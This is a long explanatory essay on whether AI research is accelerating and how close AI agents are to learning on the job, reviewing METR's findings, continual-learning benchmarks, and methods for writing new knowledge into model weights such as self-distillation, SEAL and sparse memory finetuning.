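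Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity does not measure how fast the whole company is moving.

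METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

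METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. This gives some support to Kokotajlo, but it doesn't settle his argument with Erdil. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, though no faster than before, and Erdil's doubt is about what happens when the amount of computing power is fixed. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

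METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's threshold. On 9 November, in the documentation for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The filing is therefore partly a forecast, and weaker evidence than a second measurement would have been.

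### A faster pace is not yet an explosion

Research can go twice as fast without continuing to accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections, to determine whether the acceleration would continue. The number compares how strongly each improvement helps produce the next with how quickly research gets harder. If it is 0.2, a 10 percent improvement leads to a further 2 percent, then 0.4 percent, and the total approaches 12.5 percent. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one.

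In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that the feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. Two of them called their figures "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026). They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, the relationship on which Kokotajlo's forecast most depends. They wrote that shortages of data, chips and experiments might cut an acceleration short, but they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

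The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure works like the reproduction number, its present value is between 0.1 and 0.2. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of research. Each gain in capability should also add less speed than the last, and further acceleration would need exponentially more chips and money. In September, Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but METR's November figures have weakened that point. They do little to weaken his other points, since a company can double its pace and still face diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, though they accept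 that progress has accelerated.

A twofold speed-up would still matter for memory if it lasted. Karpathy gave his estimate of a decade in October 2025, the month in which the acceleration seems to have begun, and he assumed that AI would not take over much of the research. If everything on his list now advanced 1.9 times as fast, the decade would shrink to:

10 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 5.3 years

That would end in early 2031. METR's interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 times, which gives mid-2032, to 2.8 times, which gives mid-2029. When METR included other companies' models, it found a speed-up of 1.4 times, which gives late 2032. Kokotajlo's date of 2028 is earlier than all of these because he expects the speed-up to grow.

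The calculation assumes that research on memory has sped up as much as the improvement in Anthropic's test scores, and METR's data can't show that. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI gets better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. Teaching a model to learn a job from a few months of experience, with no answer key, could be one of the tasks at which AI improves more slowly.

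## Whether notes and long contexts are enough for learning on the job

Amodei and others think long contexts and saved notes could be enough for learning a job, while Patel doubts it. If notes and long contexts are enough, a date within a year or two is much more plausible, because most of the remaining work would be engineering. In 2026 several research groups built tests that bear on this disagreement.

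### Separating learning from ability

A strong model may solve the tenth problem in a series without having learned anything from the first nine, so a high score doesn't show that an agent has learned. Most benchmarks can't be used to distinguish learning from existing ability because they reset the model before every problem.

To measure learning, researchers can run a series of related problems twice. In the first run the system keeps whatever it has stored. In the second they wipe it before each problem. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on a problem as the difference between the two results:

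gain = reward with memory − reward without memory

Different tasks have different scoring scales, so they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average without memory) ÷ (maximum − average without memory)

A normalised gain of 0.25 means that memory produced a quarter of the possible improvement. The benchmark also includes a normalised reward, which uses the same formula but takes the score without memory from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, instead of from the system itself.

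This is why a system's gain can exceed its reward. On a sequence of 19 software bugs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a total of 9.755 with the earlier bugs in its context window and 7.05 without them. GPT-5.4 scored 9.45 without memory, and the maximum was 19:

gain = (9.755 − 7.05) ÷ (19 − 7.05) ≈ 0.23

reward = (9.755 − 9.45) ÷ (19 − 9.45) ≈ 0.03

Sonnet learned a fair amount, but only enough to narrowly beat a model that started out as a better programmer and learned nothing. In poker, where Sonnet was already the better player at the start, the same calculation gives it a reward of 0.21 and a gain of 0.03.

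In a test of learning on the job, the problems in a sequence must share something that the model can't know from its training, and the agent must get enough information to discover it as it works through them. Questions taken from an existing exam would not work, because solving the first problem in a mathematics competition hardly helps with the second.

### Forty questions about one database

One of the benchmark's six sequences consists of 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The researchers added quirks like those that build up in company databases over the years. A column named "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and electronics prices are in cents while all other prices are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores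 0.

The eighth question asks for the number of verified electronics purchases. An agent that has already worked out the table and column names needs one query and scores 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93. An agent starting afresh might need three queries and score 0.80, so the gain on that question would be 0.13.

After question 20, the researchers add a new column of electronics prices to the database, leave the outdated column beside it, and rename one table, giving it a name ending in "legacy". They tell the agent about the changes, but it has to find out which of its earlier facts still hold. This is like the engineer's team moving its tests from Heron to a newer machine and leaving Heron running.

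Sonnet scored 15.0 out of 40 with the whole history in its context window and 6.5 without memory, a normalised gain of 0.25. Much of this gain came from questions on which it scored zero without memory. Claude Code, using the same model, scored 22.1 with memory and 8.2 without it, a gain of 0.44.

### Twelve systems and six sequences

The six sequences contain 301 problems. Two or three specialists checked each sequence for realism. The last column below gives the normalised gain of Sonnet with its full history in context, calculated from the task scores that Asawa and colleagues report.

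| Sequence | Problems | What an agent can learn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | 0.24 |
| Software bugs | 19 | How two code projects are organised | 0.23 |
| Patient survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival across studies | 0.07 |
| Database questions | 40 | What the tables and columns mean | 0.25 |
| Poker | 120 | How each opponent plays | 0.03 |
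| Furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows in each city | 0.71 |

The furniture sales sequence accounts for nearly half of the total gain, and without it the average gain falls from 0.25 to 0.16. In that sequence, the agent receives one store's sales for one year at a time and loses access to older data unless it has saved it. The version without memory therefore has much less data to work with, so some of the gain comes from ordinary file storage.

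The researchers compared several ways of remembering. Plain in-context learning keeps the entire history in the context window. The notepad system has the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones, while ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex compress the conversation as it grows. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page (Snorkel AI is a data company that helped to build the benchmark) lists these results:

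| System | Reward | Gain | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30.43 |
| Plain context, GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.241 | $38.60 |
| Plain context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.183 | 0.195 | $49.62 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.132 | 0.182 | $31.53 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 |
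| Plain context, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.092 | 0.155 | $7.60 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.057 | 0.120 | $27.21 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.003 | 0.081 | $13.32 |
| Plain context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.076 | 0.036 | $15.23 |

The paper's figures differ somewhat from the leaderboard's. The paper gives the top system a reward of 22.3 percent and a gain of 25.4 percent, and both can be recalculated from the task scores it reports. The discrepancy is larger for some other systems. GPT-5.4 with a notepad, for example, has a gain of 7.8 percent in the paper and 0.156 on the leaderboard. Neither source explains the discrepancy.

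Systems built specially for memory showed no consistent advantage over keeping everything in context. Asawa and colleagues make the stronger claim that plain in-context learning beats these systems. That holds for ACE and for the notepad with Sonnet, but less clearly for the others. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain is higher than plain context's on the leaderboard and almost identical in the paper, where the margins of error are 6 to 9 percentage points. Claude Code ties for the highest gain on the leaderboard.

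Notes sometimes hurt performance. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (a big blind is the larger forced bet) when the researchers wiped its memory before every hand, but only 115 when it had a notepad.

More capable models did not reliably learn more either. Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash. This counts somewhat against Lambert's expectation that larger systems with more context will look like human learners, though two pairs of models are weak evidence. The results are also becoming dated. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI still listed only the original 12 systems, the newest of which used a model from April. By then, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 led several of the company's other leaderboards but had no entry on this one.

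### Having the information and not using it

In the furniture sequence, one agent scored 0.945 for a year's forecasts and decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed in New York. It switched to a flat forecast of about 228 beds a year for the next five years, and its score fell to 0.936. It then decided it had predicted too few, and forecast 321 beds in the first year, rising by about 16 percent a year to 580 in the fifth. Both times, the agent gave its latest score more weight than everything it had seen of long-run demand in New York.

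The agent failed differently in the medical sequence, where it estimates survival for 36 groups of patients from studies that each measure only some of the relevant traits. By the fifteenth study, it had already seen three series covering traits that the new one left out. But it decided that 28 of the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate. Its reward was 0.005, while a system that knew the true pattern would average about 0.162.

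A larger context window would not have prevented either mistake, because the agents already had the information. Both are errors in weighing evidence, so better training might correct them without changing how agents store memories. That would be consistent with the engineering view, though the improvement would come from training rather than longer context windows.

In an August talk included in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, the UC Berkeley doctoral student who leads the project, tentatively suggested two reasons for the weakness of memory systems. He said that extra processing can fill the context window with irrelevant material, and that a model may be too confident in what it has already written in its memory files, which makes new information harder to absorb. He said that how to design better systems is still an open question.

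*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the underlying problem as the stability–plasticity dilemma, moved from weights to saved text. Saving text doesn't overwrite older knowledge the way changing weights can, but an agent that saves freely builds up duplicate and conflicting entries, and a search may return the wrong one. If its notes contain both "test server: Heron" and the name of the new machine, the agent has to work out which is current.

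### What skill files add

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested something close to Paleka's recipe of turning notes into skills. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks run roughly from easy to hard, and later ones often need skills used in earlier ones. After each task, the agent sees how an evaluator scored its work and can write a new skill file or revise an old one.

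The researchers ran three models through each field, once in sequence and once with a reset before every task. Working in sequence helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, or in 13 if failed outputs count as well. The average score rose by 0.078, which is 16.9 percent of the starting score of about 0.46. That percentage isn't comparable with the gains in Continual Learning Bench, which are shares of the room for improvement. On that basis the rise is smaller:

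0.078 ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.14

The largest improvements were in healthcare, where OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex went from 0.38 to 0.62 and its share of exactly correct short answers rose from 32 to 86 percent. A jump that large may come partly from learning what form of answer the evaluator accepts. That is a modest kind of learning, but still useful, since new employees also have to learn how their boss likes things done.

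The revised version of *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) isolates the effect of the skill files. In three of the fields, two models worked through the same sequence with their history and feedback but couldn't write skills.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reset before every task | 0.469 |
| History and feedback only | 0.585 |
| History, feedback and skill files | 0.582 |

On average, the skill files didn't improve performance. They usually helped when a task required an exact answer and usually hurt on open-ended tasks, perhaps because the agent followed an earlier solution too closely. The older GPT-4o wrote 384 skills across the five fields and seldom reused them, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and reused them more. Newer models may therefore be getting better at writing notes worth keeping, even if the notes don't yet work better than a full history.

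*SkillLearnBench* (2026) shows how much better agents' notes could be. It uses tasks that agents can't reliably do alone but can do with instructions written by people. The best method for getting agents to write their own instructions closed only about 45 percent of the gap between having no instructions and having the human ones, and using a stronger model did not always help. The model's weights were the same whoever wrote the instructions, so the limit on these tasks is how well agents write them. However, the researchers chose tasks for which good written instructions exist, while Patel's complaint is about skills that nobody knows how to write down.

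### When the weights may have to change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares methods that rewrite a model's instructions with methods that change its weights. Almost all the tests use Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about 8 billion weights. The researchers varied how the world changes between rounds of learning.

| What changes | Rewriting the instructions | Changing the weights |
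|---|---|---|
| The subject, from using tools to finance to biology | Fast learning, mostly lost at the next subject | One method ended at or above its starting score in all three |
| Facts on Wikipedia | Learned the most new facts but damaged unchanged ones | Results ranged from useful updates to worse damage |
| Patterns in company filings from year to year | Got worse at predicting later years | Some methods improved and others did not |
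| The state of an email account as the agent works | Helped | Helped |

Changing a model's weights does not guarantee good continual learning. Self-distillation was the method that kept all three subjects. It trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to those of an earlier copy. This protects existing knowledge when the subject changes, but it worked badly when facts changed. The model's score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, whereas the worst result from rewriting instructions was a fall from 0.32 to 0.26. A form of reinforcement learning handled the changed facts better but did badly on the company filings, where the reward was noisy.

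The Wikipedia result is the weakest evidence against relying on notes, since a deployed agent can look up the current page. The company filings are a harder case. The task was to predict whether a firm's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after it filed its annual report. Each report provides very little evidence about this, so a learner has to combine a great many of them. Reports are about 10,000 to 13,000 tokens long, so a window of one million tokens holds at most 100. One method generated its own instructions, but they ended up as generic advice on financial analysis and made its predictions for later years worse.

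A good video editor's feel for an audience comes from hundreds of small reactions, none of which would make a useful note, so it may be hard to record as text. If so, text can help an agent a lot in jobs where people can state what they know, but much less in jobs that depend on taste built up over time. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) similarly describes today's agent memory as a fast-learning system, like the hippocampus, that still lacks a slow-learning counterpart like the neocortex.

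The July comparison supports this view only modestly, because larger models are better at learning from context and, according to the paper, its results should not be treated as a ranking of methods. In the email tests, where each step depended on the agent's earlier actions, a written playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step jobs from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Training the small model's weights raised its success from zero to 40 percent, but the model learned from a stronger agent's examples rather than its own experience. Every system failed almost completely by ten steps.

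### From a hundred tasks to six months

The longest sequence in these tests is 120 hands of poker, which is far short of six months in a job. An employee who finishes ten tasks a day completes 1,250 in that time (125 working days), and many of them won't be scored. Asawa said in his talk that people keep learning over hundreds or thousands of problems, and asked whether plain in-context learning would get worse at that length. His team chose shorter sequences to limit the cost of testing.

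The tests also lack a human comparison, so nobody can yet say how far the agents are behind people. Snorkel AI is helping to produce one for some of the tasks in Continual Learning Bench. A gain of 0.25 may be less poor than it sounds, because nobody could achieve a gain of 1 on several of the sequences. In the database sequence, a gain of 1 would require answering all 40 questions correctly, including the first, without a single exploratory query.

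Cost is the other unknown. In Continual Learning Bench, keeping everything was about as cheap as the alternatives. With GPT-5.4, a full run cost $18.39 with plain context and $18.34 with Mem0. But the sequences are short, and the cost of keeping everything grows quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent adds 20,000 tokens to its history every working day and calls the model 100 times a day, each time with the whole history in context. The history is 20,000 tokens long on the first day and 2.5 million on the last. Over 125 days the model processes:

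100 × 20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 125) = 15.75 billion tokens

With a notes file that stayed at 20,000 tokens, the total would be 250 million tokens, or 63 times less. If the job lasted twice as long, the total would double with notes and roughly quadruple with the full history. Providers charge less for text already in the key-value cache, which lowers the bill but doesn't change how it grows with the length of the job.

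So the approach that did best in short tests becomes expensive over a long job, and the cheaper one relies on agents writing better notes than they do now. Compressing the history, as Claude Code does, is a promising compromise. It tied for the highest gain on the leaderboard and did especially well on the database, but on the software bugs and the furniture sales, the same model learned less with it than with plain context.

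These results fit an estimate of one or two years for agents that learn the explicit side of a job, such as where things are, what they mean and how a team likes its work done. They give much less reason to expect Patel's video editor that soon. Asawa similarly expects one or two years of easy improvements from methods that don't change a model's weights, but believes that lasting continual learning will require changing them. He would start training again from scratch, with an early stage that teaches a model how to learn. His benchmark hasn't yet tested any system that changes its own weights, partly for lack of GPUs, the chips needed to train models, and partly because he doubted that many existing systems of this kind could learn well enough for realistic tasks.

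## How close researchers are to writing experience into a model's weights

If Asawa is right that lasting continual learning requires changing a model's weights, when it arrives depends partly on how well researchers can already do that. By late 2026, several methods could write new facts or a new skill into a small model with much less forgetting than ordinary training causes. It is less clear whether these methods can keep working for months, with the kind of experience a job provides, in a model as large as the ones people use.

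### Two tasks that share a weight

A network needs only two weights, w and u, to show the problem. On task A its output is w, and the right answer is 2. On task B its output is w + u, and the right answer is 6. After training on task A, w is 2 and u is still 0.

Now train the network on task B alone. Its output is 4 too low. Raising w reduces the error exactly as fast as raising u, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount. If each step closes half of the remaining gap, training goes like this:

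| Step | w | u | Output on B (should be 6) | Output on A (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Many | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The network has learned task B but can no longer do task A. With w = 2 and u = 4, it would get both right. Training missed that solution because the error on task B contains no information about what else w is used for.

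If task B had no weight of its own, no method could fit both tasks, and the developer could only choose how to split the error between them. So remedies for forgetting need spare capacity in the model and a way to find it.

### Replaying, protecting and distilling

The most direct remedy is to replay old data alongside the new, so that training minimises both errors together:

total error = (w + u − 6)² + (w − 2)²

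Replay mixes old training data in with the new so that a model forgets less of what it has learned. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, describe it as popular and effective but inefficient, because a model has to rehearse more data as its experience grows. A commercial model has also been through several rounds of training, and the mix would need data from each.

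Elastic weight consolidation, which dates from 2017, doesn't need the old data during later training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones:

total error = error on new task + (λ ÷ 2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, roughly how much the model's old answers would change if that weight moved slightly. In the example, F is zero for u because task A doesn't use it, so training can move u freely and ends at w = 2 and u = 4. In a large network, most weights affect many tasks a little, and the penalties accumulate with each new task, so less and less of the network stays free to learn.

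Context distillation deals with the other half of the problem, which is how to get a text out of the context window and into the weights. The developer uses one model in two roles. The teacher sees a text c and a question x, while the student sees only x. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

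D = Σ P(y | x, c) × log [P(y | x, c) ÷ P_θ(y | x)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose the text is the engineer's note about her test server. When asked for the server's name, the teacher gives "Heron" a probability of 95 percent and the student gives it 1 percent. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is 4.18. It falls to 0.49 when the student reaches 50 percent and to zero at 95 percent, at which point the engineer could delete her note.

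However, the formula covers only the questions the developer trains on. A student that can name the new server may still write a script that points to the old one. Matching the teacher on questions about Heron also doesn't prevent the student's answers on other subjects from getting worse.

### Practising on its own answers

Ordinary finetuning trains a model to imitate text that someone else wrote. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead had the model being trained, called the student, write its own answer. A teacher, which was nearly the same model but with a worked example in its context window, gave the probabilities it would have assigned at each token of that answer. The student was then trained to match those probabilities.

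The researchers first checked that the teacher was worth copying. On a test of choosing software tools, the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 percent of problems by itself and 100 percent with a demonstration for each problem. Since a demonstration could give away the answer, they also read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found all of them valid. The teacher's answers stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model finetuned on the demonstrations in the ordinary way.

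The researchers then trained one model on three skills in turn. With ordinary finetuning, the model began to lose each skill once training on the next one started, but with self-distillation it kept all three, along with unrelated abilities. So at least some methods can preserve skills as well as facts. But three skills is a short sequence, and the training used expert demonstrations of each skill, which few users will write.

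*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) helps explain the result. On coding problems, a model that learned from its own attempts in this way balanced learning and forgetting better than one trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate the teacher's successful answers directly learned much less and forgot more, which suggests that the benefit comes from practising on its own answers, not just from having a good teacher.

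Self-distillation can still cause forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that it preserved performance on three subjects but halved a small model's score on Wikipedia facts that hadn't changed.

Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, point out that small, careful updates can still add up to a large drift, because each one starts from wherever the last one ended. They made two changes. The student now aims for a point between its own probabilities P and the teacher's T:

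target ∝ P^(1 − λ) × T^λ

With λ at one half, the next target for the student that gave "Heron" 1 percent would be about 30 percent, rather than the teacher's 95 percent. The method sets λ separately at each token so that the target contains a chosen amount of the teacher's information. Training also penalises distance from a frozen copy of the original model.

Across four models and two specialised tasks, models trained with this method learned more than those trained with plain self-distillation in seven of the eight combinations, and the same amount in the eighth. On tests of abilities the models already had, 73 percent of scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52 percent for the best competing method.

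Losing half a point once is negligible, but if a model lost that much every night and the losses added up, it would be 62.5 points worse after 125 working days. Anchoring the model to a frozen copy should prevent this, but it also pulls the model back towards a version with no knowledge of Heron. A developer could replace the frozen copy every few weeks, which would preserve both the new knowledge and any damage already done.

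### Lessons that a model writes for itself

In Karpathy's overnight step, a model would generate practice material from the day's events. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a version of this called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. Brief training on that list updates a LoRA add-on, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop then rewards the model for lists that led to the best answers, so it learns to write better training material.

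The researchers ran two rounds of this outer loop on Qwen2.5-7B, with 50 passages per round and five candidate lists per passage. They tested the result on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together, and compared it with simpler training material:

| Training material | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
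| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on a passage as written achieved almost nothing, so a company that simply trained its model on the engineer's remark about Heron every night might find that the model still couldn't recall it. Even implications that the untrained model wrote itself helped, which somewhat weakens Karpathy's objection that self-written material is too repetitive to learn from, at least for facts. But 47 percent is a low score for recalling text that the same model could understand when given the passage.

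With SEAL, a model can also choose how it trains. In a test on eight visual puzzles, a 1-billion-weight model selected its own training settings and ways of rearranging the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 percent), up from 20 percent before the outer loop. The researchers had picked these puzzles because the right settings were known to solve them.

Testing one candidate list took 30 to 45 seconds, because it meant training a model and then examining it. At that speed, the 500 lists in the outer loop would take four to six hours if run one after another. The outer loop doesn't have to be repeated for later passages. It also requires questions with known answers, which is a harder limitation because a day of office work doesn't come with any.

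When Zweiger and colleagues fed the model a stream of passages and updated it after each one, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. They had not included any protection against forgetting and suggest adding some.

### Changing only a few slots

In the two-weight example, a developer who knew what each weight was for could freeze w and train only u. Sparse memory finetuning is meant to do this automatically. Lin and colleagues replaced one block of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a pool of a million memory slots. The model does four lookups for each token, and each lookup retrieves only the few dozen most relevant slots, so most of the pool does not affect any given answer.

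To decide which slots to train, they borrowed a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score = share of this batch's lookups × log [(N + 1) ÷ (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and n is the number in which the model used the slot. A slot that helps with grammar might be used in all 1,000. Its score is then zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and training does not change it. For a slot used in only nine batches, the logarithm is about 4.6.

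The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, from paraphrases of each, with only the 500 highest-scoring slots free to change at each step. The researchers measured forgetting as the fall in its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions:

| Method | Fall in score on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

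All three methods learned about the same amount. The percentage falls look dramatic because the scores were low to begin with. Ordinary versions of this small model that had barely changed scored only about 0.14 out of 1, so an 89 percent fall is a loss of roughly 0.12. The researchers also used a different optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, for the sparse method, but that method still forgot less when all three used the same optimiser.

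A second experiment used 1,824 pieces of Wikipedia articles, and sparse finetuning again matched the other methods' learning with much less forgetting. These are long sequences by this field's standards, but 1,000 facts at 500 slots each could touch up to half the pool, so later facts would increasingly have to share slots. Sharing needn't be harmful, and some facts needed only 25 slots, but the experiments don't show how many facts the pool can hold.

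Each slot holds 1,024 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the changes for a single fact take up about a megabyte, while the note "test server: Heron" takes up a few dozen bytes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that text is the obvious choice for facts a system can look up. They want to use the method for things that are hard to retrieve, such as what an agent learns from its own coding mistakes, but they left skills and larger models to later work.

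In April 2026, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* added memory layers to models that had already been trained, so a company could try the method without training a model from scratch. Learning new facts again caused little forgetting, whereas full finetuning taught the models little and made them much worse at school-level maths problems.

### Weights that change at different speeds

Google's Nested Learning involves a more thorough redesign. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, treat the context window and the fixed weights as two extremes, one updating at every token and the other never. Their Hope model fills the space between with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. A block with interval C changes once every C tokens:

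new weights = old weights − Σ (learning rate × gradient)

The sum covers the last C tokens. In a made-up example, suppose one block updates every 500 tokens, a second every 5,000 and a third every 50,000. The engineer's remark about Heron would affect the fastest block almost at once, but the slowest only after a long day's work. If the fastest block later overwrote the name, a slower one might still hold it and help restore it.

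For the main tests of continual learning, the researchers converted Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models learned to sort customer questions and encyclopedia entries into dozens of categories, with new ones added over time. They did better than models that used in-context learning, models that used elastic weight consolidation, and models with a separate learner attached.

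In another test, models had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, and translate both into English. With ordinary in-context learning, performance collapsed when the languages came one after the other. Hope with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well as in-context learning did on each language separately. The learning still happened in context, so the test doesn't show what the model would remember in a new session.

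The researchers also trained Hope models from scratch. The largest, with 1.3 billion weights, averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a transformer of the same size. But this version of Hope replaces attention altogether, and it scored 14.8 on a harder test of finding specific items in 16,000 tokens, compared with 61.4 for a transformer. A version that kept attention scored 60.8. Weights that change during use therefore seem to supplement the context window rather than replace it.

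Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general. They see it as a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to discard some information to store more. They also modelled only the quick consolidation that happens in brains soon after learning, and left out the replay that happens during sleep, which they consider at least as important.

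Google's later sleep framework and *Language Models Need Sleep* address that missing stage, but both were still research in late 2026. In a night's training based on the methods above, the model might write questions about the day's sessions, as SEAL does, and answer them with the transcript in view. It could then learn to give the same answers without the transcript, changing only a few memory slots and replaying some older material. Each step has worked separately in small models, but they may work less well together, because a mistake in the questions would pass through every later step and into the weights.

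### Near in one sense

The published tests leave different gaps:

| Method | Size of model | What it learned | Still to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | 7 billion weights in the tool test | Three skills in turn | Long sequences, and learning without demonstrations |
| SEAL | 7 billion | Facts from 200 passages | Lasting retention, and learning without an answer key |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | Skills and larger models |
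| Hope | 8 billion converted, 1.3 billion from scratch | Two languages and several sets of categories | Memory across sessions |

None of these models has more than 8 billion weights, while Karpathy put the leading models of 2025 at roughly a trillion.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is optimistic about the same research. An "overhang" is progress held up by one missing piece, in this case a way to move information from the context window into the weights. The essay predicts that techniques like Hope and its predecessor, Titans, will appear in leading models before long. Its evidence on scale is thin, since the largest Titans experiment used a model with 760 million weights and the essay reports finding no one who had applied the method with more computing power.

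Experiments on small models may, however, overstate how much models forget. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that in wider networks, learning a task changes fewer weights, and the changes for different tasks overlap less. Pretrained models also forget less than those trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with model size. Long training can cause another problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things. Developers already use measures that reduce this considerably, such as gently shrinking the weights during training.

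The essay therefore treats forgetting as a fairly minor problem, but it doesn't conclude that continual learning is nearly solved. It describes distillation and self-written training data as promising ways to carry knowledge forward, but probably not sufficient, because nobody can distil every session or train on unlimited synthetic text. Even a method that stored every session perfectly could leave models poor at using one task to help learn the next, which the essay presents as a more serious problem than forgetting.

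Distillation has a related limit. The student learns to answer as the teacher does, so it usually can't learn more from an experience than the teacher inferred from it in context. In Continual Learning Bench, an agent had years of furniture sales data but kept overreacting to the latest sale. Distilling its conclusions would have made that temporary error persist in the weights. SEAL's outer loop can reward better conclusions, but only where somebody can score them.

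A reader of the overhang essay suggested that the main shortage is suitable training data. The long texts that developers train on are mostly books, PDFs and snippets joined together, and these seldom show someone failing, receiving feedback and improving. On that view, Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning if trained on the right examples. Another reader replied that people have built-in signals for what is surprising or important, and that something similar might work in a model. Both suggestions fit Asawa's plan to teach models how to learn.

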